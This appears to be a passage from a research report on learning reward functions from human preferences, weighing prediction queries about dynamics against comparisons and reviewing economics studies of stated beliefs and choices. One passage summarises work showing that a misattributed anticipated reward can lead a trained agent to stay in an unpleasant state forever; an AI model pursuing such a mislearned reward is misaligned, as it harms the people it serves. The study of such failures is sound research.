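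Researchers who use actual outcomes in place of beliefs have the same problem. For example, they might record whether the robot fell on each trip and treat that as what the labeller expected. Even if the labeller's expectations are right on average, each outcome differs from the expectation by a random amount. *Accounting for Expectational and Structural Error in Binary Choice Problems* shows that, under rational expectations, this difference acts as ordinary measurement error. It proposes an estimator that allows for both this error and unobserved influences on the choice.

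### When people act on a different belief

All these methods assume that a person's answers and choices come from the same belief. The bucket and drawing experiments give reason to doubt this, since the same students seemed to use different physics in different tasks. Ben may say the chance of a fall is 30% when he has time to think about it, but choose roads as if it were 15%.

A researcher can allow for this by adding an offset δ between the two beliefs, preferably on the log-odds scale so that the result is always a valid probability:

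log-odds(belief behind choices) = log-odds(stated belief) + δ

Ben's 30% has log-odds of −0.85 and 15% has log-odds of −1.73, so his offset would be about −0.89. If the same offset applied on a steeper path where he says 60%, he would choose as if the chance were 38%.

The offset brings back the original identification problem. Ben's choices determine only the product of probability and penalty, which is 3. With no offset his penalty is 10, and with an offset of −0.89 it is 20. Both explanations fit all his choices and answers, however many we collect.

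To separate the penalty from the probability, the researcher needs choices in which one of them is already known. Suppose that in a game where a fall loses 30 points and each unit of detour loses 1, Ben is indifferent between the roads when the detour is 4.5 units. If he cares only about points, he is acting on a probability of 4.5/30, or 15%, which gives the offset directly. The researcher can also tell him that 30 of the last 100 trips ended in a fall and let him choose. If he believes the figure and acts on it, the researcher can infer his penalty from his choices. The researcher can also infer it from how he compares a robot that has already fallen with one that arrives late.

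It may be impractical to do this for everybody. A researcher can measure the offset in a small group and assume that others have a similar one, but should then test whether it is stable across people and scenes. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) addresses a comparable problem, in which people both choose between options and state what an option is worth to them. It assumes that tastes and noise follow bell curves, estimates the average preference behind each kind of answer, and often rejects the hypothesis that the two averages are equal. That comparison is easier because both kinds of answer measure preferences, whereas choices between roads measure a belief only once the researcher knows the penalty.

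A less ambitious test may be enough when people's stake in an event distorts their reports, as Ben's bonus did. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, adds one observation to an ordinary belief question. This can show whether a report differs from the real belief and in which direction, but not by how much.

Even without extra data, a researcher can check whether an offset could change the decision. Suppose the offset has a standard deviation of 0.5 around zero on the log-odds scale. Ben's belief could then be from about 14% to 53%, and his penalty from about 6 to 22. At the true risk of 5%, the cliff path is best for him unless his penalty is above 40, so the offset wouldn't change the decision. Ana's penalty could be from about 24 to 155, which includes 40, so the researcher should collect the extra choices from her.

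### Learning the reward without asking

The strongest alternative to prediction queries is to account for people's expectations using the preference data. In the usual model of preferences, partial return, people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. But people also like a clip because of what they think it will lead to, and a system that uses partial return can wrongly attribute this anticipated reward to the clip itself.

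Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give an example in which this leads to the worst possible result. An agent spends a long time in a neutral state, passes through an unpleasant state with a reward of −1, and then reaches a goal with a large reward. A person likes to see the agent enter the unpleasant state because the goal comes next. If the system learns to give that state even a twentieth of the goal's reward, and the wait in the neutral state is long enough, the agent's best policy is to stay in the unpleasant state forever, and the person gets −1 at every step. They also prove that if people compare single steps and care about anticipated rewards, the usual method learns the anticipated value instead of the reward, even with unlimited data.

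Marklund and Van Roy had already proposed a remedy, the bootstrapped return. It scores a clip that visits states s₀ to s_T as

r(s₀,a₀) + … + r(s_T−1,a_T−1) + V(s_T)

The first terms are the rewards in the clip. V(s_T) is the future reward the person expects from the clip's final state. The system applies the logistic choice rule to the difference between two clips' scores and fits both r and V to the choices. It then discards V and trains the agent on r.

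The system can tell a state's reward from its V because the reward counts whenever a clip passes through the state, while V counts only when a clip ends there. Suppose a robot on a grid is looking for treasure that lies to its right, and each step has a reward of −1. In one clip it takes one step left, to the edge of the grid, and in another it takes two steps right. A person who thinks a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right may prefer the first clip. Partial return can explain a strong preference for that clip only by making the step left rewarding. The bootstrapped return can instead give the left edge a high V, and the system can learn from clips that pass through the edge and end elsewhere that being there is not rewarding in itself.

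Marklund and Van Roy justify the method with two axioms about a person's preferences:

1. Some reward function describes the person's preferences between complete, endless futures, including uncertain ones.
2. The person has a fixed picture of how the agent and the world will behave, and prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the futures that would follow under that picture. In this picture, where the agent starts makes no difference to how much time it spends in each state in the long run.

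They prove from these axioms that some pair of functions r and V accounts for all the person's preferences between clips, and that in any such pair, r correctly describes the person's preferences between complete futures. This holds even if the picture in the second axiom is completely wrong, because the picture affects r only by subtracting a constant, the average reward per step that the person expects. Subtracting the same amount from every step doesn't change which future is best.

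The last part of the second axiom rules out some ordinary beliefs. A labeller who thinks that a robot stays forever either at its destination or at the bottom of the cliff violates it, because the robot's long-run behaviour then depends on where it starts. Marklund and Van Roy show that adding fictitious states to the model can make the result hold in some cases where the axiom fails.

They tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a grid of 25 squares. One knew that the walls were solid, while the other thought the grid wrapped around and so gave every corner a high value, since each seemed close to the goal. The simulated people compared short random clips that always ended on different squares. From either person's choices, the program recovered the same reward function, with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 after about 15,000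 choices.

That is 600 choices per square of a very small grid. Multiplying the first person's values by 2, 4 or 8 made learning even slower, because V then had more influence on the choices. Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended on the same square, because V cancels out and the choice depends only on the rewards. Researchers who can choose the clips should use such pairs where possible.

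The method also works if people ignore the future altogether, since V can be zero everywhere. But it fails if people judge actions by regret (how much worse each action is than the best one available) and are wrong about the dynamics. V can't account for their mistakes because they affect the score of every action in the clip, not just the score of its final state. Marklund and Van Roy show that the partial return and regret models also fail in this case.

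### What predictions can still add

Several other models include anticipated futures but differ in what they assume people expect. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes one that adds the value of the final state and subtracts the value of the first. Both values are for an agent that acts optimally, and the model assumes that the labeller knows the dynamics. *SP3O* (2026) assumes only that labellers understand how situations follow one another under the policy they are judging, and suggests that they can learn this by watching the clips.

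Dandekar's model depends on what the labeller believes the agent will do after an action. Dandekar proves that if a wrong belief makes the labeller misjudge an action's long-run value by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For example, if γ is 0.9 and the labeller misjudges an action by 1 point, the agent loses at most 10 points. The proof assumes noiseless preferences between single steps and an agent that can learn a separate action for every state.

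*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to partly finished chains of reasoning, which people judge by imagining how they will continue. Its regret-based training improved results on mathematical reasoning and human preference data. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) describes a way to learn values from people who interrupt a robot and show it what to do instead. The method uses what the robot had done, what it was planning to do and the person's correction.

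None of these models involves asking labellers what they expect. When the clips show the outcomes that matter and choices are easy to collect, a researcher may not need to ask. But the bootstrapped return can't recover the reward of an outcome that no clip shows. Ana and Ben see two roads on a map and never see a robot fall, so all their concern about falling, −pc, is in V for the start of the cliff path. The system discards that V and learns nothing about c. A researcher who can't show them falls can recover c by asking them for p.

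Predictions also help when people judge by regret. Once researchers know what dynamics a labeller has in mind, they can use those dynamics, instead of wrongly using the real ones, to calculate the labeller's regret for each action and look for the reward function that explains the choices.

V is also a poor guide to what will happen when beliefs change. It shows that the second simulated person liked corners, but not why. If that person learns that the walls are solid, all the fitted values become out of date. With a dynamics model, the researcher can correct the one wrong rule and recalculate V from the rewards.

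The two simulated people in this example differed only in whether they thought a robot could leave through one wall and return through the opposite one. A researcher who suspected this could ask, "The robot is at the left edge and moves left. Where is it now?" If the person's other beliefs about how the robot moves were correct, the answer would let the researcher calculate 25 unknown values instead of fitting them. To check those other beliefs, the researcher could also fit V freely to the choices and see whether it agrees with the calculated V.

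## What studies with both predictions and choices found

If a system uses Ben's answer of 30 falls in 100 trips to work out how much he minds a fall, it assumes that he also had 30% in mind when he chose the inland road. Testing that assumption requires predictions and choices from the same people. In reward learning, Dandekar's driving study collected preferences and a rough measure of beliefs, but did not use the beliefs to estimate what people wanted. Most of the evidence comes from economics, where researchers have asked people which offers a stranger would accept, how likely they are to get pregnant, and what they would earn with a particular degree.

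These questions differ greatly from predicting the path of a ball. They concern other people's behaviour or the respondent's own life, and people answer them slowly, with numbers. A labeller watching a clip of a robot reacts within seconds to something moving. The economic studies can therefore show that stated beliefs sometimes improve estimates of what people want, but not that a click on a predicted landing place will do the same.

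### Fair offers and the fear of refusal

In *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population using Experimental Decisions*, Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008) took up Manski's problem of the even split. They ran the ultimatum game on a Dutch internet panel that represents the general population. Each of 377 proposers divided 1,000 points, worth €10, by choosing one of eight splits. None of the splits was even, so every proposer had to offer more or less than half. Another 335 people said which of the eight offers they would accept. The proposers also estimated how many people out of 100 would accept each offer. They did this after making their own offers, so that the questions could not influence their choices, and they were not paid for accuracy.

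Proposers' expectations differed substantially from the real acceptance rates, but many correctly predicted that responders would be less likely to accept all 1,000 points than a nearly even split. Over 90% of responders would accept a nearly even split, while only about 55% would accept all 1,000 points.

In the model, the value of a split to a proposer is the number of points they keep, minus a loss if the other person gets more or less than they do. The loss from being d points ahead is

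β₁d + β₂d²/1000

and a similar formula, with different numbers, covers being behind. Because a refusal leaves both people with nothing, the proposer multiplies the value of each split by the chance that the other person will accept it, then picks the best offer, with some random error. Bellemare and colleagues estimated the model once with stated beliefs and once on the assumption that every proposer knew the real acceptance rates. A supplement to the paper gives both sets of average estimates for proposers, from which the losses in the last two rows follow.

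| | Using stated beliefs | Assuming correct expectations |
|---|---|---|
| β₁ | 1.314 | 3.117 |
| β₂ | 0.221 | −2.331 |
| Loss from being 100 points ahead | 134 points | 288 points |
| Loss from being 1,000 points ahead | 1,535 points | 786 points |

According to the right-hand column, people strongly dislike having a small advantage but find taking everything almost acceptable. A proposer who minded inequality slightly less than this would keep all 1,000 points if nobody could refuse the offer.

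Bellemare and colleagues checked that prediction with another 260 people who had played a dictator game, in which the other person has to take whatever they get. Expectations about refusal don't matter in this game, so it tests the estimated preferences on their own. The model that assumed correct expectations predicted that 67% of dictators would give nothing, but only 7% did. It also predicted that 2% would give 450 points, but 51% did, making it the most popular choice. The model with stated beliefs correctly predicted that 450 would be the most popular choice, although it predicted too few of these offers and too many of 550.

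This is good evidence for using stated beliefs, since neither model was fitted to the dictators' choices. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the model that assumed correct expectations gave all the proposers the same beliefs, while the other let their beliefs differ. Some of the improvement may therefore come from allowing any differences at all. The estimate of β₂ in the right-hand column is also imprecise, with a standard error of about 1.4. Hardly any proposers in the ultimatum game tried to keep everything, so there was little data for predicting how dictators would feel about doing so.

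The researchers also used the model with stated beliefs to simulate the offers of different groups of men without jobs. Young, educated men and older, less educated men both made nearly even offers, but the younger men did so mainly because they expected people to refuse lower offers, and the older men mainly because they disliked inequality. The two groups would have looked much the same from their offers alone.

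### Contraception

In *Pill, Patch, or Shot?*, Delavande (2008) asked 100 women, most of them American college students, for their chances of getting pregnant, catching a sexually transmitted disease and having side effects with different methods of contraception. Delavande combined these answers with the methods the women actually used in a random utility model, which adds up a method's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are and how much they matter, and treats the rest of its appeal as random. Effectiveness, protection against disease and a partner's disapproval mattered most. Koşar and O'Dea report that the model's estimates would have been different if Delavande had assumed that all the women held the same, correct expectations. But 97 of the 100 women already used modern contraception, so the study provides little evidence about why some women use none.

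Miller, de Paula and Valente (2025), in *Subjective expectations and demand for contraception*, studied that question in Mozambique. They screened for women who lived with a partner and did not want a child in the next two years, and found 651 eligible. The women gave probabilities by placing up to 20 dried beans on a grid. Forty percent underestimated the chance of pregnancy without contraception. A model similar to Delavande's predicted that correcting this mistake would raise contraceptive use among these women by 6.7 percentage points.

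Most of the women also greatly underestimated how well hormonal methods work, but the model predicted that correcting this would have almost no effect on their choices.

At the end of the interview, Miller and colleagues told the women that 17 out of 20 sexually active women who use no contraception get pregnant within a year. Among those who had put their own chance of this below 85%, the average belief then rose by 23.5 percentage points, and the share who intended to use contraception rose by 4.4 points. For the same change in belief, the model had predicted that actual use would rise by 4.8 points.

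The two numbers are close, but they measure different things. The women said whether they intended to use contraception "at some point in the future", which is a weaker commitment than using it now. Women whose initial estimates were above 85% also lowered them without becoming any less likely to say that they would use contraception. This counts slightly against the theory that these beliefs drive the choice, although a risk of 85% may still have been high enough to make contraception worthwhile.

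### College majors and school places

People who like an option may also expect more from it. A student who loves engineering may expect to earn a lot as an engineer, partly because they love it. Another student may dislike engineering and expect to earn less from it. Comparing the two students' choices will overstate how much money matters to both.

Wiswall and Zafar (2011), in *Determinants of College Major Choice*, dealt with this by changing students' expectations. They asked undergraduates at New York University what they would earn with each major, how good they would be at it, and how likely they were to graduate in it. They then showed the students the true earnings and other characteristics of people with each major, and asked again.

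The full model covers ability, uncertainty about earnings, future work and marriage, but a simplified version is enough to show why asking twice helps. Suppose that for each major

log-odds of choosing it = taste + b × log(expected earnings)

If the information changes a student's expected earnings but not their taste, subtracting the first answer from the second gives

change in log-odds = b × change in log(expected earnings)

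Taste has cancelled out, so b measures only the effect of expected earnings. Wiswall and Zafar found that comparing different students had severely exaggerated this effect. When they used the changes instead, a 1% rise in expected earnings in one period of life raised the chance of choosing a major by only about 0.03% to 0.07%. Taste was by far the most important factor in students' choice of major.

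The difference between these estimates shows that collecting stated beliefs once may not be enough. It doesn't show what would have happened if the researchers had assumed correct expectations, because both estimates use stated beliefs. A labeller who finds cliffs upsetting may both overestimate the risk of a fall and avoid cliffs for other reasons. Comparing them with calmer labellers would then overstate how much of the avoidance comes from the perceived risk. Bonhomme and Denis address the same problem in their work on spending by using changes in a person's beliefs over time to control for preferences that stay fixed.

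The students reported only how likely they were to choose each major, and people don't always do what they say they will. Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, looked at Americans who had estimated their chance of working in two years if their health was good and if it was bad. Their answers implied that poor health would raise the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points, but its actual effect two years later was smaller. The information experiments in New York and Mozambique therefore show only that stated beliefs can affect stated choices, while a designer of a reward-learning system would also want to know about actual choices.

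Koşar and O'Dea describe a study of real school choices by Adam Kapor and colleagues (2020). Under some systems for assigning places, parents who think their favourite school is out of reach have a reason to list another one first. A researcher who assumes that parents know the true odds may conclude that they prefer the other school. Kapor and colleagues surveyed families in an American school district and estimated a model in which parents could be wrong about their children's chances. The model implied that families would be better off under a system that gives them no reason to list schools in anything but their true order of preference. A planner who assumed correct expectations would have concluded that the same change would make families worse off, so the assumption about beliefs affected the decision as well as the estimates, as it did with Ben's route.

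Koşar and O'Dea also describe Jochem de Bresser's study of a pension reform in the Netherlands. A model that used people's own expectations of how long they would live explained their response to the reform better than one that used official life tables.

### Do people act on the beliefs they report?

Economists' most direct tests of whether people's choices match the beliefs they state use simple games, where the payments are known, so a stated belief implies a best move. Schotter and Trevino (2013) review these experiments in *Belief Elicitation in the Lab* and conclude that people generally act on their stated beliefs.

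One of the first was an experiment that Yaw Nyarko and Andrew Schotter published in 2002. Pairs of people played the same game 60 times, choosing Red or Green, and one player's gain was always the other's loss. Before each round, players stated the probability that their opponent would choose each colour, and a quadratic scoring rule determined their payment for the prediction. The researchers compared these stated beliefs with beliefs calculated from the opponent's earlier moves:

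belief in Red = (x₁ + wx₂ + w²x₃ + …) / (1 + w + w² + …)

Here x₁ is 1 if the opponent's latest move was Red and 0 if it was Green, x₂ does the same for the move before, and so on. The weight w sets how quickly older moves lose influence. If the latest move was Red and the two before it were Green, the formula gives a belief in Red of 100% when w is 0, 57% when w is 0.5, and 33% when w is 1.

Players' stated beliefs explained their choices much better than the beliefs calculated with any version of the formula. Players made the best move for their stated beliefs about 75% of the time, almost twice as often as for any of the calculated beliefs.

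Other experiments have found similar rates. Charles Manski and Claudia Neri reported 89% for a game of hide and seek with two boxes. Two other studies found rates between 63% and 69% in games with three moves, where random play would succeed only a third of the time. These rates are hard to judge without knowing how much was at stake in each choice. Under the logistic rule from the cliff example, a labeller who states their belief perfectly still picks the better road only 73% of the time if its advantage is 1.

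In a 2008 experiment by Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker, people played 14 games once each, with three possible moves per game, and learned nothing about the results until the end. The researchers estimated which beliefs would best explain people's moves and which would best explain their paid predictions, allowing for random error in both. In most of the games, they could reject the hypothesis that the two sets of beliefs were the same on average.

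The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they asked different questions. Nyarko and Schotter asked whether stated beliefs explain choices better than the alternatives do, while Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker asked whether people act on exactly the beliefs they state. Suppose Ben says a risk is 30%, acts as if it were 20%, and the true risk is 5%. He isn't acting on exactly the belief he stated, but his answer is closer to the 20% he acts on than the true risk is. The settings may also have contributed to the different results. Nyarko and Schotter's players had 60 rounds with the same opponent to form a belief and get used to acting on it, while people playing an unfamiliar game once may have had no settled belief to report.

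Elisabet Rutström and Nathaniel Wilcox found in 2009 that inferred beliefs could do better than stated ones in a game with very lopsided payments. The numbers below are the first player's payments.

| | Opponent plays Left | Opponent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| First player plays Up | 19 | 0 |
| First player plays Down | 0 | 1 |

The researchers inferred the first player's beliefs by fitting a learning model to the moves in earlier rounds. These inferred beliefs predicted the player's moves better than stated beliefs did, but stated beliefs better predicted how much the moves varied.

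The payments may be part of the reason. If p is the believed probability of Left, Up earns 19p on average and Down earns 1 − p, so Up is better whenever p is above 5%. A player who believes 4% but reports 7% will seem to make the wrong move by playing Down, just as a small error in Ana's answer put the robot on the wrong road. Inferred beliefs aren't affected by reporting errors. Stated beliefs might have done better than inferred ones in a game where the threshold was near 50% and people's beliefs were further from it.

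Asking for beliefs also changed how people played. First players who made paid predictions behaved differently from those who were not asked for predictions, but those who named the opponent's next move without payment did not. The players who were not asked took about 20 rounds to form beliefs as accurate as the paid group's were from the start. Schotter and Trevino think this faster learning may be an advantage, because economists often want to know how people behave once they have learned the game. It is a problem for reward learning, because the beliefs that shaped the preference data are the ones the labeller held without being asked for predictions.

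Investors are a well-known example of a weak link between predictions and choices outside the laboratory. A 2021 study by Stefano Giglio and colleagues matched survey answers from clients of Vanguard, a large American investment company, with the clients' holdings. Investors who expected higher returns from shares owned more of them, but the differences in holdings were much smaller than standard theory would predict from their forecasts.

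### Why answers and choices may disagree

Noise in people's answers can weaken the measured link between their stated beliefs and their choices. If investors often round or guess when they forecast, their holdings will seem to respond only weakly to their beliefs, just as noisy reports halved the estimated penalty for a fall. This kind of noise is not evidence against the assumption that people act on their beliefs, and researchers can correct for some of it by repeating questions.

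People may also use different knowledge for answering and for acting. The students in the pendulum study put the bucket in sensible places and then drew impossible paths. In a game, someone may choose a move by a rule of thumb and form a belief about the opponent's move only when a researcher asks, so that the belief plays no part in the choice. This explanation would fit the results of Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, but it is hard to confirm because they also found that people chose much the same moves whether they stated their beliefs before or after playing.

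Finally, people may believe what they say but have other reasons for their choice. Schotter and Trevino describe an experiment in which some players repeatedly made a move that was wrong given their stated beliefs, because they wanted to teach their opponent to expect it. In Mozambique, the model predicted that contraceptive use would rise by 7.5 percentage points if all women expected their partners to approve, compared with 2.7 points if those who underestimated the risk of pregnancy learned the true risk. Among Giglio's investors, holdings followed forecasts more closely for people who paid attention to their accounts and traded often, so inertia probably explains part of the weak response. Labellers can also have other reasons, such as instructions to mark down any clip in which the robot leaves the road.

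One way to tell these explanations apart is to give people the probability instead of asking for it. If Ben's choices respond properly to a stated risk of 10% or 30% that he has no reason to doubt, then he can act on a belief, and the problem is with his answers. If his choices barely respond to the stated risks either, better questions about his beliefs won't help, and the model of what he wants needs another term.

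It also helps to choose a situation where few other motives apply. In a study of inflation that Schotter and Trevino describe, Americans first reported their expected inflation rate for the next year. After some unrelated tasks, they made ten choices between an investment with a fixed return and one whose return depended on inflation. The choices closely matched the stated beliefs. People who changed their forecast between surveys also tended to change their investments in the direction, and by roughly the amount, that economic theory predicts. The contrast with the Vanguard investors suggests that people can act on their forecasts when a choice is simple and presented directly to them, as it usually is for a labeller comparing two clips.

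Research on motion has an advantage over all of these studies because it can test the same person many times and check each prediction against where the parcel landed. A labeller can predict and judge 50 throws in an afternoon, whereas an economist can't observe 50 college outcomes for the same student.

### Checks for a new study

A researcher who plans to use predictions in reward learning can test the central assumption with the same labellers and the same robot.

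| Check | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|
| The fitted dynamics model predicts the person's answers about new scenes | The model has the wrong form, or the person doesn't use one consistent set of beliefs |
| Stated beliefs predict new choices better than the true dynamics do | The choices rest on other beliefs, or the answers are too noisy to be useful |
| Two forms of question give the same belief | At least one of the questions is shaping the answer |
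| The person gives similar answers on another day | The answers are mostly noise, or the person has learned something in between |
| Choices change when information changes the belief | The belief doesn't drive the choice, or something stops the person from acting on it |

Passing the first check is necessary, but it is weak evidence, because someone who remembers school physics could answer every question consistently and still use different beliefs when judging clips by eye.

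The second check comes closest to the purpose of the exercise, but it works only with suitable scenes. On the original cliff path, Ben's choices imply that the risk multiplied by the penalty is 3. A model that uses his stated belief of 30% explains this with a penalty of 10, and one that uses the true risk of 5% explains it equally well with a penalty of 60. The two models will also fit equally well on any other path where Ben overestimates the risk sixfold.

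The researcher therefore needs a path where Ben's error is different. Suppose a wide gravel path runs above the same drop, and both the true risk and Ben's stated risk are 10%. The first model gives a product of 1 and the second a product of 6. With a detour of 2, the first predicts that he will go inland 27% of the time, and the second 98%. If Ben goes inland in 5 of 20 choices, that is strong support for his stated beliefs. If he does so in 19, he is acting on something closer to the true dynamics than what he says.

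Besides comparing the model that uses people's stated beliefs with one that assumes the true dynamics, the researcher can test whether Ana's answers predict Ben's choices as well as Ben's own answers do. If they do, the answers may contain information about labellers in general but nothing useful about Ben in particular. Given Rutström and Wilcox's results, it also makes sense to include a model that infers beliefs from earlier choices on tasks with known rewards.

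For the third check, half of the labellers can estimate how many trips in 100 end in a fall, and the other half how many end safely. Bellemare and colleagues split their proposers in a similar way. Proposers who estimated how many people would accept an offer gave lower acceptance rates than those implied by the estimates of how many would refuse, especially for very unequal splits. The researchers assumed that the belief behind the offers lay halfway between the two, which is reasonable but hard to verify. If the labellers' two sets of estimates differ enough to change the best route, the researcher should keep the question whose answers better predict choices, even if the other gives more accurate predictions of the robot.

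The researcher should disguise the scenes in the retest, as with any repeated question. In one experiment in Schotter and Trevino's review, people came back a day or a week later to play the same 12 games with the rows or columns rearranged and a constant added to the payments.

The retest also shows how strong a link between answers and choices it is reasonable to expect. If errors are independent, the correlation between the two will not exceed, apart from chance,

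√(retest correlation of the answers × retest correlation of the choices)

If the two measures have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the ceiling on their correlation is 0.63. A correlation of 0.45 between stated beliefs and choices would then be fairly good, but it would be disappointing if people gave almost the same answers and made almost the same choices each time they were tested.

The last check is the most convincing, because it can separate the effect of a belief from the effect of a taste that happens to go with it. Suppose the researcher tells Ben that only 5 of the last 100 trips ended in a fall, and he lowers his estimate of the chance of a fall from 30% to 15%. With a penalty of 10, his estimate times the penalty falls from 3 to 1.5, so he should now go inland 38% of the time instead of 73%. The researcher needs to ask for his estimate again, because assuming it had dropped all the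 way to 5% would lead her to predict too large a change in his choices and wrongly conclude that he responds too little to his beliefs.

The information should be as plain as possible. A video of a robot smashing onto rocks could make a fall seem worse as well as more likely, and the researcher would not know which change had affected the choices. A random half of the labellers should instead get an irrelevant fact, such as the robot's weight on a path where weight makes no difference, to show how much choices change without new information about the risk. Some labellers should learn that a risk is higher than they thought and others that it is lower, since the women in Mozambique changed their intentions in only one direction.

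Some labellers should also make choices without answering any prediction queries, because stating predictions may change what people choose. In three experiments on contributions to a common fund, asking people what they believed others would give lowered their own contributions in one, raised them in another, and made no difference in the third. If labellers who answer prediction queries judge the clips differently from those who don't, the researcher can collect preferences before predictions.

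People may also repeat the new figure out of politeness without believing it. Miller and colleagues devised a test for this that needs no extra participants. They estimated how strongly intentions were related to beliefs using only the answers given before the women received the information, then compared this with estimates that also used the answers given afterwards. If the women had only been trying to please the interviewer, the two estimates should have differed. Miller and colleagues found no sign of such a difference among the women who had underestimated the risk.

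## What prediction questions cost and how many to ask

Prediction questions take up labellers' time, and so do checks on whether labellers act on their answers. The researcher also has to pay for the answers, build a screen for collecting them and explain the task. Extra questions tire labellers, which can make their comparisons less careful. Asking about falls may also make labellers more afraid of the cliff path, which would change the preferences the researcher is trying to measure.

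### Published times and prices

How long a comparison takes depends mostly on how much there is to watch or read. Comparing two videos for picture quality typically takes about 15 seconds, according to *Hybrid-MST* (2018). Evaluators in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) had up to two minutes to judge replies from language models. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took about seven minutes (419 seconds) to choose between two long replies to a difficult query. Labellers may also have to wait between rounds of training. *RIME* (2024) reports that labelling clips of Hopper, a simulated robot, took about 5 minutes, but each person spent about 20 minutes in total.

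*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) paid participants $16 an hour. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* aimed to pay $15 an hour, based on the times in a pilot study. In one of its experiments, people learned a driving game on a small grid, compared 50 pairs of paths and earned $3.75. At $15 an hour, that covers 15 minutes, or 18 seconds per comparison with the lesson included. But the researchers discarded the data of 33 of the 60 participants, who had misunderstood the game or had not paid attention. If everyone received the full amount, each usable set of 50 comparisons cost $8.33.

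A prediction can be quicker than a comparison. Smith and Vul's students each caught a hidden ball 648 times, which is feasible only if each attempt takes a few seconds. Describing a whole distribution takes longer. In *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions*, Crosetto and de Haan gave people 15 to 45 seconds to copy one on screen. The fewest people dropped out when they could shape the distribution by clicking and dragging. All the interfaces tested have free versions for common survey programs, which saves a researcher much of the programming. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* confirms that paying people by results also takes longer than paying a flat fee.

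A question about something people have already studied may add little time. When annotators marked passages in two long replies as well as choosing between them, the time rose from 419 to 455 seconds, or by 9%. The percentage is small because the comparison already took so long. Adding the same 36 seconds to a video comparison that takes 15 seconds would more than triple the time.

### A budget for 50 labellers

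Suppose a comparison takes 30 seconds, a prediction takes 20, and labellers earn $15 an hour.

| Plan for each labeller | Time | Increase | Pay for 50 labellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 comparisons | 2 h 30 min | | $1,875 |
| 300 comparisons and 10 predictions | 2 h 33 min | 2% | $1,917 |
| 300 comparisons, each with a prediction | 4 h 10 min | 67% | $3,125 |

Ten predictions take about as long as seven comparisons. Three minutes of instructions would nearly double that time, but the predictions and instructions together would still add only about 4% to the total time.

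Building the interface may cost far more than collecting the answers. If a programmer needs 20 hours at $60 an hour, the interface costs $1,200, compared with $42 for the labellers' extra time. A project that has already paid for the interface can therefore add a few more questions cheaply. A very small project may do better with a survey form or a conversation.

### Why a few predictions can be worth more than many comparisons

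Extra comparisons reduce random error, but they leave the bias from a wrong belief. The average squared error of an estimate from n comparisons is roughly

bias² + v/n

where v measures how erratic the choices are. Only the second term shrinks as n grows.

Ben believes the risk of a fall is 30%, and his real penalty for a fall is 10. Suppose he only compares the cliff path with a detour of 2, and his predictions have independent errors of 10 percentage points.

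| What the system uses | Labelling time | Inferred penalty | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 comparisons, assuming Ben knows the true risk of 5% | 2.5 hours | 60 | 2.6 |
| 1,200 comparisons, with the same assumption | 10 hours | 60 | 1.3 |
| 293 comparisons and 10 predictions | 2.5 hours | 10 | 1.1 |

Quadrupling the number of comparisons raises the probability the system assigns to the wrong answer, and hiring more labellers would not help if they shared Ben's belief. Replacing seven comparisons with ten predictions removes nearly all the error.

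The bias also matters more as the dataset grows. In *PAWS* (2026), ten people each made 50 comparisons for each of two robot tasks. If the comparisons for one task were choices between Ben's two roads, one person's 50 would leave a random error of about 11% in the product of risk and penalty, and all 500 would leave about 3%. A belief that is off by 10% would be hard to notice in one person's data, but would be the main source of error in the pooled data.

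Comparisons are more useful than prediction questions when labellers already know the dynamics well. Ana's belief of 5% is correct, so a system that assumes so estimates her penalty of 60 to within about 2.6. If the system instead used the average of ten noisy answers, a typical error of 3.2 percentage points in that average would put its estimate anywhere from about 37 to 163. As a rough rule, if a labeller's m answers have independent errors of size σ, their average is more accurate than assuming correct beliefs only if the labeller's belief is wrong by more than σ/√m. When a researcher doesn't know whether it is, partial pooling can reduce the error.

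Comparisons are also better when the clips show everything that matters, or when every plausible belief would lead to the same robot behaviour.

The number of predictions to ask for depends on how far the belief is from the point at which the decision changes. If that distance is d, the researcher needs about

m = (2σ/d)²

answers to keep the average two standard errors from the threshold. For both Ana and Ben, the threshold is 7.5%. Ben's belief is 22.5 points away, so one answer is enough. Ana's is 2.5 points away, so she would need 64 answers, which would take 21 minutes. It makes more sense to ask everyone two or three times, then ask people near the threshold whether the risk is above or below 7.5%.

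### Whom to ask, and about which comparisons

The choice of design depends on how much labellers resemble one another.

| Who makes predictions | Added time for 50 labellers | What the design assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Every labeller, 10 each | 2.8 hours | A person holds the same belief across similar scenes |
| A random 10 of the 50 labellers, 10 each | 0.6 hours | The other 40 hold a similar mix of beliefs |
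| 20 other people, 10 each, with 5 minutes of instructions | 2.8 hours | These people resemble the labellers and have seen the same things |
| Every labeller, on the 15 comparisons where beliefs matter most | 4.2 hours | The researcher's list of plausible beliefs includes the real ones |

A random subsample shows how much beliefs vary, but not what each labeller outside it believes. Suppose half the labellers are like Ana and half are like Ben. Their average belief is 17.5%, and dividing 3, the product they share, by 17.5% gives a penalty of about 17, which is neither Ana's nor Ben's. The subsample is enough if beliefs barely vary, or if the researcher can predict them from something known about every labeller, such as experience with robots. If the subsample shows two groups with different beliefs, the researcher should ask every labeller.

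Asking a separate group the prediction questions protects the preference data, because the labellers never see those questions. *One Step at a Time* (2020), which studied how groups learn to cooperate, used this design. The researchers feared that asking about beliefs would contaminate their main experiment, so they repeated it with 24 new people and asked them what they expected others to do. They admit that these people may have made up the stated beliefs after choosing, to justify their choices. In a robot study, the separate group should watch the same clips as the labellers, because the labellers may learn a lot about the robot from 300 comparisons.

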